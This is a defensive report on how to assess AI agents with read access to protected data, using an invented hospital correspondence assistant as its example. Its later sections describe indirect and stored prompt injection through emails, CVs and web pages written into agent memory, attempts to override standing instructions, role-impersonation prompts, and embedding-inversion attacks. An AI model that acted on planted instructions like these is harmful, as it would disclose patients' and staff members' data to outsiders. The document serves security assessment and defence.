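# Security assessment of AI agents that can read protected data: what the documentation should cover, whoever the vendor is

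## What an agent with read access is, and what a security assessment records

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which decides which tools to call to complete a task. Many agents work with an organisation's own information. An employee asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent searches mail, files and databases and writes an answer. An organisation can limit such an agent to read access, which is permission to retrieve data but not to change it. The agent then cannot delete a record or send a letter to the wrong address, but it can still disclose what it reads to the wrong colleague or to someone outside the organisation. A security assessment is the examination, and the written record of it, that an organisation uses to decide whether to give the agent access to its data.

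The rest of this report uses an invented but ordinary agent as its example, a hospital's correspondence assistant with 400 staff users. The assistant reads each user's mailbox, including mail from outside the hospital, as well as an index of 2 million files and a read-only view of the patient records. It can search the web but has no write tools. Its answers appear in a chat window that displays links and images.

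### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, comes closest to an official US definition. It describes an "SI agent" as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

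The model only takes in text (or images) and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. The surrounding software, which the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness, passes text to the model, looks for tool calls in the output and carries them out. Because the harness and the tools are ordinary software, an engineer can build firm security limits into them that do not depend on what the model writes.

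A tool is a function, such as a web search, that the harness can run when the model calls it. A connector is a tool that lets an agent query one source. The hospital assistant has three connectors, one each for the mailboxes, the file index and the patient records. Some developers build connectors to a shared open standard, the Model Context Protocol, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a connector's security depends on how carefully they implement it.

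The instructions are standing text in which the vendor or the hospital sets out the model's job and what it should avoid. Memory is a store where the agent writes notes that it can read later, sometimes in a different session. The description above doesn't show whether the hospital assistant has memory. The hospital would need to ask, because a note written during one user's session can resurface in another's.

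All of these are in the context window, which is the text available to the model at one moment, including instructions, the user's request, retrieved data and tool results. The model can repeat a patient's diagnosis once it is in the context window, for example after a tool fetches it, but not before then unless the model learned it in training.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a clinic secretary asks the assistant, "Did we answer the GP's letter about moving Mrs Hale's appointment, and what did we tell her?" It might proceed as follows.

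1. The harness fills the context window with the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the secretary's question.
2. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox connector and a search phrase. The harness runs the search and adds the results, four emails, to the window. The GP, who works outside the hospital, wrote one of them.
3. None of the emails contains the hospital's reply, so the model calls the file index. Ten passages come back, among them part of a letter.
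4. The letter mentions a new date. The model queries the patient record to check it, and the connector returns the appointment along with whatever else the read-only view includes for that patient.
5. The model writes two sentences and a link to the letter. The chat window displays them.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describes this pattern as a loop in which the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. The agent chose all three searches to answer the secretary's one question.

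Step 3 is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a data store and placing the results in the context window before the model answers. Usually, software cuts the files into passages in advance and computes an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a query arrives, the software computes its embedding too, finds the stored passages with the nearest embeddings, and gives the model only the top few, not the rest of the 2 million files.

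This search measures only nearness in meaning, so another mechanism has to determine whether the secretary should be allowed to read a passage. The index also needs protection. Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can invert embeddings to recover the text behind them, and that the scores used to rank passages can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection. The index is a second copy of much of the hospital's file store, so an assessment that lists only the file store is incomplete.

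The secretary saw two sentences, but the context window held four emails, ten passages and part of a patient's record, and the search phrases contained a patient's name. Filtering the final answer for confidential information covered most of the problem for a plain chatbot with no access to other data. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have no such single checkpoint, because sensitive data passes through queries, retrieved rows, tool arguments and memory before any answer exists. A log file or a third-party tool may receive data that the user never sees.

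The window also held the hospital's instructions and an outsider's email as one continuous text. This mixture allows prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text it is processing as an instruction.

### Read access and protected data

"It can only read" is a common reassurance, and it is partly justified. Security practice distinguishes the confidentiality of data from its integrity (nobody has altered it improperly) and its availability (it is there when people need it). Taking away an agent's write tools removes the most direct ways it could damage integrity and availability, but does much less to protect confidentiality.

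The Frontier Model Forum offers a more useful test, which judges a tool's risk by which data it can reach, what it can change, and whether it can send anything past the limits set for it. The term "read-only" covers only what the tool can change. The hospital assistant can reach a great deal of data, and information can leave the hospital even though the assistant has no write tools. A web search changes nothing at the hospital, but it sends the search words to somebody else's server.

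Protected data is data whose disclosure is restricted by law, contract or internal classification. At the hospital it includes:

- health records, which privacy law covers almost everywhere;
- personnel files, such as sickness notes and disciplinary letters;
- legally privileged documents, meaning confidential exchanges with lawyers that the hospital may withhold even from a court, and may lose the right to withhold if they get out;
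- credentials, such as passwords and API keys (the strings by which one program proves its identity to another).

Any inventory should list credentials separately because a leaked password, unlike a leaked letter, may open a whole system that the agent was never connected to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, says that the accumulation of API keys, users' prompts and documents in a RAG store makes agents attractive targets.

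Protected data spreads beyond the system built for it. Staff discuss patients by email, and somebody once saved a spreadsheet of salaries to a shared folder. The patient record system probably has careful access rules, but Lahjouji and Colaco observe that files usually have no access model of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. Even a file's name can disclose protected data, for example if it is "Disciplinary hearing" followed by a surname. For the hospital, the 2 million files may well be a harder problem than the patient records, although the records look more sensitive.

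### What the assessment records

NIST's glossary defines a *security assessment* as the testing or evaluation of security controls, the measures that protect a system, to determine how far they are implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome. A control can be configured correctly and still fail to operate as intended. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that reads office documents and mail, was summarising emails that their organisations had marked confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) traces the problem to a bug that let the assistant bypass the rules protecting the Sent and Draft folders. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), the labels were in place and the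 customers had configured the rules correctly. The material included legal memos and health information, Britain's National Health Service flagged the issue internally, and the repair was still incomplete in mid-February. An assessor who checked only the settings would have missed the fault, but could have found it quickly by asking the assistant to summarise a labelled draft.

A security assessment involves both checking controls and doing what NIST calls risk assessment, which means identifying threats and vulnerabilities and judging the risk in light of the controls planned or in place. A useful record for an agent covers both, is dated, and has seven parts.

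| Part | What the assessor writes down |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Which components the assessment covers, in which version, and which it leaves out |
| Data | Each kind of protected data the agent can reach, and the harm its disclosure would do |
| Threats | Who might want the data, and how they could influence the agent or receive its output |
| Controls | Each limit on the agent, and the component that enforces it |
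| Evidence | The test result, configuration or log behind each finding, with its date |
| Residual risk | What could still go wrong after the controls, known deficiencies included |
| Decision | Approval, refusal or approval with conditions, and the name of the person who decided |

The boundary is harder to draw for an agent than for most software. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment & Authorization Handbook* (2025), components belong to one system if, among other things, they have the same direct management control, function and general operating environment. Applied strictly, those criteria could leave the hospital with a very small system, because the mail server, the file store and the patient records each have their own managers, and the model may well run on the vendor's computers. Each piece might have a sound assessment even though nobody had examined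 the path from an outsider's email, through the model, to a patient's record. The Department of Commerce allows some common sense in drawing the boundary, and a sensible boundary for an agent includes every source that can put text into the context window and every place the output can go. The hospital need not reassess its mail server from scratch, but it does need to document what the assistant can do with it.

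Under the same handbook, the description of each control should include planned inputs, expected behaviour and expected outputs. These are hard to specify for an agent because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, according to the ASD's ACSC guidance. An assessor can check the statement "The connector rejects any query for a patient outside the user's clinic", whereas "The assistant will not discuss other people's patients" only expresses a hope about the model's output.

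NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, written in 2018 for US federal agencies, is the fullest model for the last two parts of the record. Some risk always remains, and only one person, the authorising official, may accept it. The assessor reports facts and makes recommendations. The people who run the system may attach a rebuttal, but it does not change the findings. After someone repairs a fault, the assessor adds the new result and keeps the old one. A hospital outside the US government does not have to follow the framework, but it would do well to name an official with this role, because otherwise a system can go live with a known risk that nobody has agreed to accept.

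Organisations sometimes substitute another document for this record. The most technical substitute is a penetration test report. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance by attempting to breach a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques. The results belong under "evidence". The hospital learns from them what the testers managed to do in the days they had, but not whether the assistant should have had access to the personnel files.

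A certification is an outside body's statement that a product or company met a published standard. NIST lets assessors reuse certification results and, under appropriate circumstances, a vendor's own test results, which avoids much repeated work. But the certifying body examined the product as the vendor presented it and did not examine this hospital's shared folders. A vendor questionnaire, the list of security questions that a customer sends to a supplier, gives the hospital the vendor's account of the product, which still needs supporting evidence. The hospital needs that account because it cannot inspect the vendor's servers, and NIST makes the customer responsible for ensuring that an outside provider supplies the information the decision requires.

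### Why the questions name no product

The Frontier Model Forum's test for a tool mentions no vendor and does not need to, because the risk of any product depends on what the agent can read, who can give it text and where its output can go. This is true whether the hospital buys the assistant or builds it. Asking every supplier the same questions also lets the hospital compare their answers, which it could not do with a list built around one product's feature names.

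Products also change between assessments. A vendor that hosts the service can replace the model or add a feature to the chat window, and a record that setting X is on loses its meaning when the vendor renames it. The Frontier Model Forum expects safeguards to need continuous reassessment for this reason. Official checklists also lag behind products. NIST lists single-agent systems among the proposed subjects for its tailored sets of controls, but in October 2026 the only outline on the project page covered predictive AI, a different kind of system.

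Assessment questions can be vendor-neutral even though real faults are specific. The Copilot bug, for example, affected particular folders, and no general principle would have predicted which ones. The question "Can the agent retrieve an item that its rules exclude, from any location it can reach?" applies to every mail assistant on the market, and the assessor answers it by trying each folder in the product being assessed. A vendor-neutral assessment still has to distinguish between types of agent, because a coding agent and a mail assistant differ in architecture and need different controls, whoever sells them.

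The ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The hospital's assistant, which reads 400 mailboxes and the patient records, plainly goes against the first recommendation and may go against the second. The hospital could refuse the assistant on these grounds, and refusal is a legitimate result of an assessment. If it wants to go ahead, it should first record that it is departing from the advice and be able to defend the departure with facts about this particular assistant.

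## Retrieval boundaries: what the agent can read, and on whose authority

To defend that departure, the hospital needs to know what the assistant can read when a particular member of staff uses it. A retrieval boundary is the rule that determines which data an agent may retrieve in a given session, together with the mechanism that enforces it. An assessor has to examine both, because a sensible rule can be weakly enforced.

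### Permitted and effective read sets

The permitted read set is the data that the agent should be able to retrieve in a session. An item belongs to it only if the user may read it, the agent may read it and the task calls for it:

permitted read set = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is everything the user has permission to open, A is everything the organisation has made available to the agent, T is everything that serves the task's purpose, and ∩ means only what the sets have in common.

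Suppose the clinic secretary is allowed to open 30,000 of the hospital's 2 million files. The hospital has closed its personnel and legal folders to the assistant, which excludes 2,000 of those files. Another 16,000, such as rotas and training slides, have nothing to do with correspondence. The permitted read set is the remaining 12,000 files.

The effective read set is everything the agent can retrieve in the session, whether or not the policy permits it. A wrong setting, a software fault or a shortcut in the design can make it much larger than the permitted set, and the model could disclose the excess by mistake or an attacker could expose it. The effective set can also leave out records the agent is permitted to read. That isn't a leak, but *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) points out that a clinical query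 that misses an authorised record can change a treatment decision.

Purpose is the hardest of the three conditions to enforce, because permission systems usually record who may open a file and seldom why. Lahjouji and Colaco describe purpose-based access control, which checks each access against the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. Engineers have enforced it across data warehouses with automatically generated views that mask whatever a declared purpose doesn't need. The hospital could similarly give the agent a view of its patient records that shows only appointment dates and clinic names. The agent could then have answered the secretary's question about Mrs Hale without her diagnosis entering the context window. Files have no columns to mask, so the practical substitute is to exclude whole folders from what the agent can read.

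### Delegated identity and service accounts

Each connector has to sign in to its source. With delegated identity, it signs in as the user. It receives a token, a digital credential that represents the user, and the file store applies the same rules as if the user had opened the folder by hand. With a service account, the connector signs in under its own account, which has the same permissions whoever is asking.

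A service account is convenient because one set-up serves every user and scheduled jobs can run when nobody is signed in. But the account must be able to open any file that any user might need, which at the hospital means all 2 million. When the secretary asks a question, the file store receives the request from the service account, which may read everything, and grants it. If the standing instructions tell the model to use only documents the secretary is allowed to see, that sentence is the only thing limiting the agent to the secretary's 30,000 files.

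The choice of identity determines how much a successful attack can reach. With delegated identity, an outsider who redirects the assistant during the secretary's session, for example with instructions planted in an email, can reach at most 30,000 files. With the service account, the same attack can reach all 2 million from any of the 400 users' sessions, including a new temp's. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which a user with few privileges manipulates an agent with many into doing something the user could not do directly. As an example of overly broad permission, they describe a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

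Even when an agent acts on a user's delegated authority, the same agencies recommend giving it a distinct identity with its own keys. A connector can present both the agent's identity and the user's. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes a search service that shows a document only if the calling application has the right role and the user's token matches the document's permissions, which amounts to enforcing U ∩ A.

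In two 2025 preview releases of that service, an application that presented its own key but omitted the user's token received every document in the index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a query without a user token now returns only public documents. An assessor can test any product for the same failure by sending a query with no user attached and checking whether it returns protected documents.

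### How permissions get into a search index

Delegated identity is simplest for a mailbox, because the mail server holds both the messages and the rules about who may read them. The file index is a copy of the files, so the rules about who may read them have to be copied too. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how one of its teams did this for a customer's documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Other products follow much the same steps.

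1. An ingestion program reads every file that is to go into the index. No user is present, so it runs under a service account. Microsoft's team let the program read only the sites that an administrator had named, and warns against the broader permission that opens every site in the organisation.
2. The program cuts each file into passages and computes an embedding for each passage.
3. It asks the file store who may open the file. Many files inherit their permissions from a folder, so the program works out the resulting list of users and groups. It records them by permanent ID, because names and email addresses change.
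4. It writes each passage to the index with its embedding and a copy of that list.
5. When the secretary asks a question, the search software looks up the secretary's ID and groups and returns the nearest passages whose lists include one of them.

An index built without step 3 contains no access rules. To measure the effect, Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, put 300 invented documents from three departments into a single system, then ran 300 searches in which a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did, and the check added about 19 milliseconds to an answer that took several seconds. Every search was for forbidden material, so the leak rate in ordinary use would be lower.

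The copying in step 3 can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Microsoft warns that a program that doesn't expand groups into their members can silently expose data too widely. Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft says permissions beyond that limit may not be enforced. A file that staff have shared person by person for ten years may be near the limit.

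### Filtering before the search and after it

In step 5, the software can either restrict the index to permitted passages and then find the nearest among them, or find the nearest passages in the whole index and then remove the forbidden ones.

Suppose the system fetches the 20 nearest matches and the filter then removes 18. The model receives two passages, even if the index holds another fifty useful ones that the secretary may read but that ranked 21st or lower. *Filtering vector search results*, a manual page for the open-source search engine OpenSearch, warns that filtering after the search may return significantly fewer results than requested when the filter is restrictive.

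The problem is severe at the hospital. The secretary may read 1.5% of the files, so if permission had no connection with subject matter, 20 matches would contain 0.3 permitted ones on average. (Two is higher than that because a secretary mostly asks about their own clinic.) Han and colleagues define an "inflation factor" as the number of items in the index divided by the number the user may read, rounded up. For the secretary, it is 2,000,000 / 30,000, or 67. To find 20 permitted matches, the software would have to examine about 67 × 20 = 1,340 candidates on average. Arceo and Narsing tried fetching five times as many passages as they needed and filtering afterwards. The search found all the passages it should have when the index held 100, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000. Poor retrieval is also a security problem, because the quickest way to fix an assistant that finds nothing is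 to loosen the filter.

Specialists disagree about whether it is safe to search first and filter the results afterwards. OpenFGA, an open-source system for checking permissions, calls this the most common approach and says that the model receives only permitted documents whether filtering comes before or after the search. Microsoft lists it as a pitfall because the data has already reached the application. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "insufficient alone" because if the filter fails, nothing else stops a forbidden passage from reaching the model. The measurements also conflict. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites a finding that the search-first pattern exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries, while Arceo and Narsing found no leaks when they filtered after the search.

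Much of this disagreement seems to be about where to count a leak. If the search service itself removes the 18 passages and returns only two, a working filter leaks nothing. If the service sends all 20 to another program for filtering, the 18 have already left the store and may remain in that program's logs and error reports, even though the model never receives them. The assessor should therefore find out which program removes the passages and where it runs. Arceo and Narsing note that when filtering depends on software on the user's side, a tampered copy can skip it, so they enforce it on the server.

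Filtering before the search avoids most of these problems, but it depends on the copied permission lists being correct. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one family of defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a separate index for the most sensitive material, but a passage that several groups share then has to be stored several times. The hospital can avoid this duplication for personnel and legal files by leaving them out of the assistant's index altogether, which takes little work and is easy to verify.

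### Why a model told to withhold results is not a boundary

Some designs leave the filtering to the model. The harness puts all 20 passages in the context window and instructs the model to use only the two that the secretary may read. The forbidden text is then already in the window, the model's behaviour varies from one run to the next, and a planted instruction can contradict the original one. A demonstration usually doesn't reveal these problems. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak any context it receives, so their system decides what is permitted before it assembles the context. They also ran 90 prompts designed to get around the restrictions, for example by impersonating someone in another role. None got anything past the permission filter, because a prompt's wording has no effect on it. Without the filter, ordinary search retrieved another department's data for 62% to 80%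 of the prompts.

*ARBITER* (2025) tested language models as the filter. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of cases caught) on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were between 0.32 and 0.43 with no filtering, and one model that checked only the outputs reached 0.55. A fixed filter did best, with precision of 0.87 to 0.92 and recall of 0.93 to 0.99. Current models would probably score higher than the 2025 models tested, although Lahjouji and Colaco found that even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly. A higher score would still not be enough, because a model that judges 99% of requests correctly gets 100 out of every 10,000 wrong, and an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until the model misjudges it.

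The instruction is still worth including because it may prevent some accidental disclosures, but the assessor should ignore it when working out the effective read set.

### Revoked permissions and old decisions

Suppose the secretary moves from oncology to outpatients on Monday and loses access to the oncology folder. The file store blocks the next attempt to open it. But the index still has the access list it copied at the last ingestion, and Microsoft warns that a user may continue to see the content until the next ingestion. If ingestion runs weekly, the delay can be seven days plus the length of the run. The hospital could run it more often, or have the file store trigger an update whenever permissions change. Microsoft's customer accepted a delay with a known upper limit, which is reasonable if someone chose that limit deliberately.

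The delay can depend on how the administrator revokes access. Azure AI Search looks up the user's group memberships at the time of the query, but relies on a copy of each document's access list. Removing the secretary from the oncology group should therefore take effect quickly, while removing the group's access to a folder has to wait for the next ingestion. A test that covers only changes to group membership will understate how long revocation can take.

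A similar problem arises when an agent checks permissions only at start-up. ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision. The remedy is to check permissions at every call, but this does not remove what the agent has already fetched. If the secretary leaves a conversation open over the weekend, Friday's oncology passages are still in the context window on Monday. The hospital therefore also needs to limit session length, and some designs also lower the agent's permissions during the session.

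### Embeddings, caches and memory as copies

An organisation might protect the index less carefully than the files because embeddings are only numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested how much text an attacker could recover from stolen embeddings. Their method uses two small models. The first predicts the text from the embedding, and the second computes the embedding of that prediction, compares it with the stolen one and revises the prediction, up to five times. Training both models took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

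For one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models, the attack recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and none was a clinical note. Some included stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. Passages in a hospital index are usually much longer, so exact recovery would probably be rarer. But an attacker does not need every word, and a surname and a diagnosis fit easily into 60 characters.

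The attacker must first obtain the embeddings, and usually also needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. All the methods compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) require one or the other. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model. The hospital should give the index the same classification as the most sensitive file in it.

Caches are easier to overlook. Many systems store recent results and reuse them to save time and money. Suppose a consultant asks for a summary of complaints about the clinic, and the system saves the answer under the wording of the question. If the secretary types the same question an hour later, the system may return the consultant's answer without applying the permission filter. The system can prevent this by storing each result under the user's identity as well as the question, and discarding it when that user's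 permissions change.

Memory can carry data in the same way, and it lasts longer. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks in which one user words a request so that the agent reveals other users' memory entries. They also found that no control they surveyed yet meets the obligation to delete or revoke data that an agent has already written to memory. If the hospital's assistant has memory, the simplest safe arrangement is a separate store for each user, with an expiry date on every entry. The hospital should ask the vendor the same questions about copies held by the provider.

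### Harmless fragments that reveal a secret

Permission checks apply to one item at a time. Suppose the secretary may see that a surgeon's clinics are cancelled from March, that a colleague is covering "until further notice", and that the surgeon has a weekly booking in the occupational health room. Each is ordinary office information. If asked why the surgeon is away, the assistant could combine these facts and say that the surgeon is seriously ill, which might not even be true.

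Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage and count it among the least protected risks. Of the mechanisms they reviewed, only information-flow control covers both this and inference across a whole session. It labels each piece of data and tracks the labels as the agent combines them. Without it, giving the agent fewer sources for each task still limits what it can combine, which is a practical reason to take the T in the formula seriously. The record should list what remains as residual risk, since no setting on the individual files would remove it.

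### Oversharing

So far we have taken U, the set of things the user may open, as given, but it is often wrong. In December 2026 a comic video showed a fictional employee asking Microsoft's Copilot for help with her goals and learning from a file marked "Don't Share" that her job would end in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security researchers are already seeing such cases. Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing and considers it one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

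An agent can respect every permission and still cause this harm. The salary spreadsheet in the hospital's shared folder may have been open to all 400 users for six years without consequence, because nobody knew it was there and finding it would have taken hours of dull searching. The assistant removes that effort, so the existing permission error is easier to exploit. Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on this kind of difficulty to deter curious people, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

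Delegated identity gives no protection here, because the secretary's token grants access to the spreadsheet. The hospital has to correct the permissions or block the assistant's access to the folder, and it should do so before launch.

### The confidential-label fault

Organisations can also exclude material from an agent by labelling it. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a certain label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) includes a simple demonstration. The author sent a message about a made-up "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. (Even that reply confirms that the project exists.)

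This is the type of rule that failed for the Sent and Drafts folders in January 2026. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" in advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, and said in an update on 10 February that a fix was rolling out. In a statement printed in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* (Knutsson, 2026), Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that the user had written, and said that it had since deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. It added that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations were affected.

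The first of those assurances is fair but incomplete. The users had written the emails, so U had not changed and no colleague gained access to them. But the customers had used labels to exclude those emails from A, and the agent read them anyway. The effective read set was larger than the permitted one for at least 13 days, from the first customer reports on 21 January to the advisory. This matters because text in the context window can end up in logs, or leave the organisation if someone has planted instructions there. The claim that the policies remained intact is too generous, because the product was not applying them.

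### Restricting access or detecting misuse

Bargury draws a different lesson from cases like Brenda's. In comments to Fortune that People Matters also carried, Bargury compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of "Whac-a-Mole", because agents act for users, work on users' computers and find data nobody explicitly gave them. On this view, organisations should assume an agent will find sensitive data and concentrate on detecting when this happens and reacting fast. Bargury's company sells that kind of detection. According to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026), the company's platform locates the agents in a business, works out what each one is for and monitors them in real time.

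Part of the argument is right despite the commercial interest behind it. The hospital will never finish reviewing 2 million files one by one, and new mistakes will appear while it tries, so it needs some monitoring whatever else it does.

The opposing principle is least privilege, giving each account only the access its task requires. ASD's ACSC calls strict adherence to it critical for agents. The main reason is that detection usually comes after the agent has read the data, and sometimes after the data has gone. The hospital cannot undo the leak of a diagnosis by changing it, as it could with a password. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 433 IT professionals, in which DLP products had blocked only 16% of the reported detections before data left, and just over a third of incidents came to light afterwards. A company that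 sells a newer kind of DLP took part in the survey, so it had an interest in unflattering figures, and the survey covered leaks in general, not only those through agents. Least privilege also works against attacks that nobody has learned to recognise, and it leaves the monitoring team with less to watch.

Access can also be restricted by whole site or source rather than file by file. Office365ITPros recommends a SharePoint feature that hides entire sites from Copilot, and other products can do the same by leaving a source out of the index. For the hospital, this might take a dozen decisions about personnel, legal and management folders. Those decisions would put the most sensitive material out of the agent's reach, and monitoring could then concentrate on the rest. Bargury's advice is to "apply defense in depth", meaning several overlapping layers, and restricting what the agent can read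 is a sensible first layer.

### What to document

The record of a retrieval boundary can be short, as long as it covers each source separately. For example, an assistant that reads a mailbox through a delegated identity and a file index through a service account needs a separate entry for each.

| Item | What the assessor writes down | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every store the agent can query, and every copy of it, including indexes, caches and memory | Compare the connector settings with the vendor's data-flow diagram |
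| Identity | For each source, whether the connector uses the user's identity, a service account or both | Send a query with no user attached |
| Filtering | Which program removes forbidden items, and whether it does so before or after the search | Inspect what the search service returns, before the model receives it |
| Exclusions | The labels, folders and record fields closed to the agent | Place a labelled test item in every folder type, including Sent and Drafts |
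| Revocation delay | The longest time before a withdrawn permission takes effect | Remove a user from a group, then a group from a folder, and time each |

Assessors who want more detailed requirements can find them in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a vendor-neutral catalogue with chapters on access control and on memory, embeddings and vector databases.

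The most informative test uses accounts of different rank. The hospital could create one each for a consultant, a clinic secretary, a personnel officer and a new starter who belongs to no special group. For each account, the assessor creates a file that only that account can read and puts a unique invented phrase in it. The assessor then uses each account to ask the assistant about all four phrases, which gives 16 combinations, of which only four should succeed. The assessor has to check both the chat answers and what the connectors returned, because a model can receive a forbidden passage and not mention it. Repeating the consultant's successful question word for word from the secretary's account will show whether the two share a cache.

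The assessor can also use the new starter's account to ask the agent open questions about salaries, redundancies, disciplinary hearings and passwords. This account has only the access that everybody has, so anything sensitive the agent returns is open to all 400 users, and the hospital can correct that before launch.

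## Prompt injection and outbound routes: how reading becomes disclosure

The hospital could set every permission correctly and still lose data to someone who has no account there. An outsider can email a member of staff who uses the assistant. When the assistant finds that email during an ordinary search, the outsider's text enters the context window alongside the hospital's data. The outsider can then steal data only if the model acts on that text and there is an outbound route for the data.

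### The kinds of prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters text where the user's question belongs. The attacker is usually the user, such as a temp who types that the standing instructions no longer apply. With delegated identity, the temp gains little, because the temp's own permissions still apply.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the system writes something that the system later processes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Emails, referral letters and web pages can carry instructions in the same way.

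Stored prompt injection leaves an instruction where the agent will read it again. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a web page built by researchers at the security company Varonis. When Microsoft's Copilot summarised the page, the researchers' instructions entered the user's permanent memory store. Changing the password or re-enrolling the device did not remove them. An instruction in an email also persists, but the agent reads it only when a search finds the email, and deleting the email removes it. An instruction in memory can affect later conversations on other subjects, and it remains after the original page has gone.

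Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection, because they think a rude or dangerous answer embarrasses the model vendor and isn't their problem. The confusion also appears in research papers such as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which includes a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak among its examples of prompt injection.

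A model that refuses every request for a napalm recipe in a vendor's tests may still follow a planted instruction, because the instruction need not involve anything objectionable. It might only require the hospital's assistant to find a letter and display an image, which the assistant does all day.

### The confusable deputy

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. Engineers have largely beaten SQL injection, an older attack, and the comparison can lead people to expect the same success against prompt injection.

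1. A language model does not separate data from instructions. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A label such as "the following is an email from outside" is only more tokens in the same sequence.
2. The dependable cure for SQL injection relies on exactly that separation. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. In the attack, a visitor types a command into, say, the surname box of a web form, and a careless program pastes it into its own command. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever arrives as a surname, even if it reads like a command.
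3. There is therefore no equivalent of the parameterised query for a model. Developers can train it to put instructions above data, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but all of these add a distinction to a technology that lacks one.
4. The model is thus an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as a service account that opens files for a user who has no right to them. They cannot repair the model in the same way, so some risk remains whatever they add.

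David C says in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and in another that it can't be. The premises support the more cautious claim. Without a built-in separation between instructions and data, nobody can offer a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives, but that doesn't establish how often attackers will fool a well-trained model in practice.

One could reply that if a small enough share of attacks succeeds, the missing guarantee may matter no more than it does for a door lock. That share is falling as developers keep training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text and filters keep improving.

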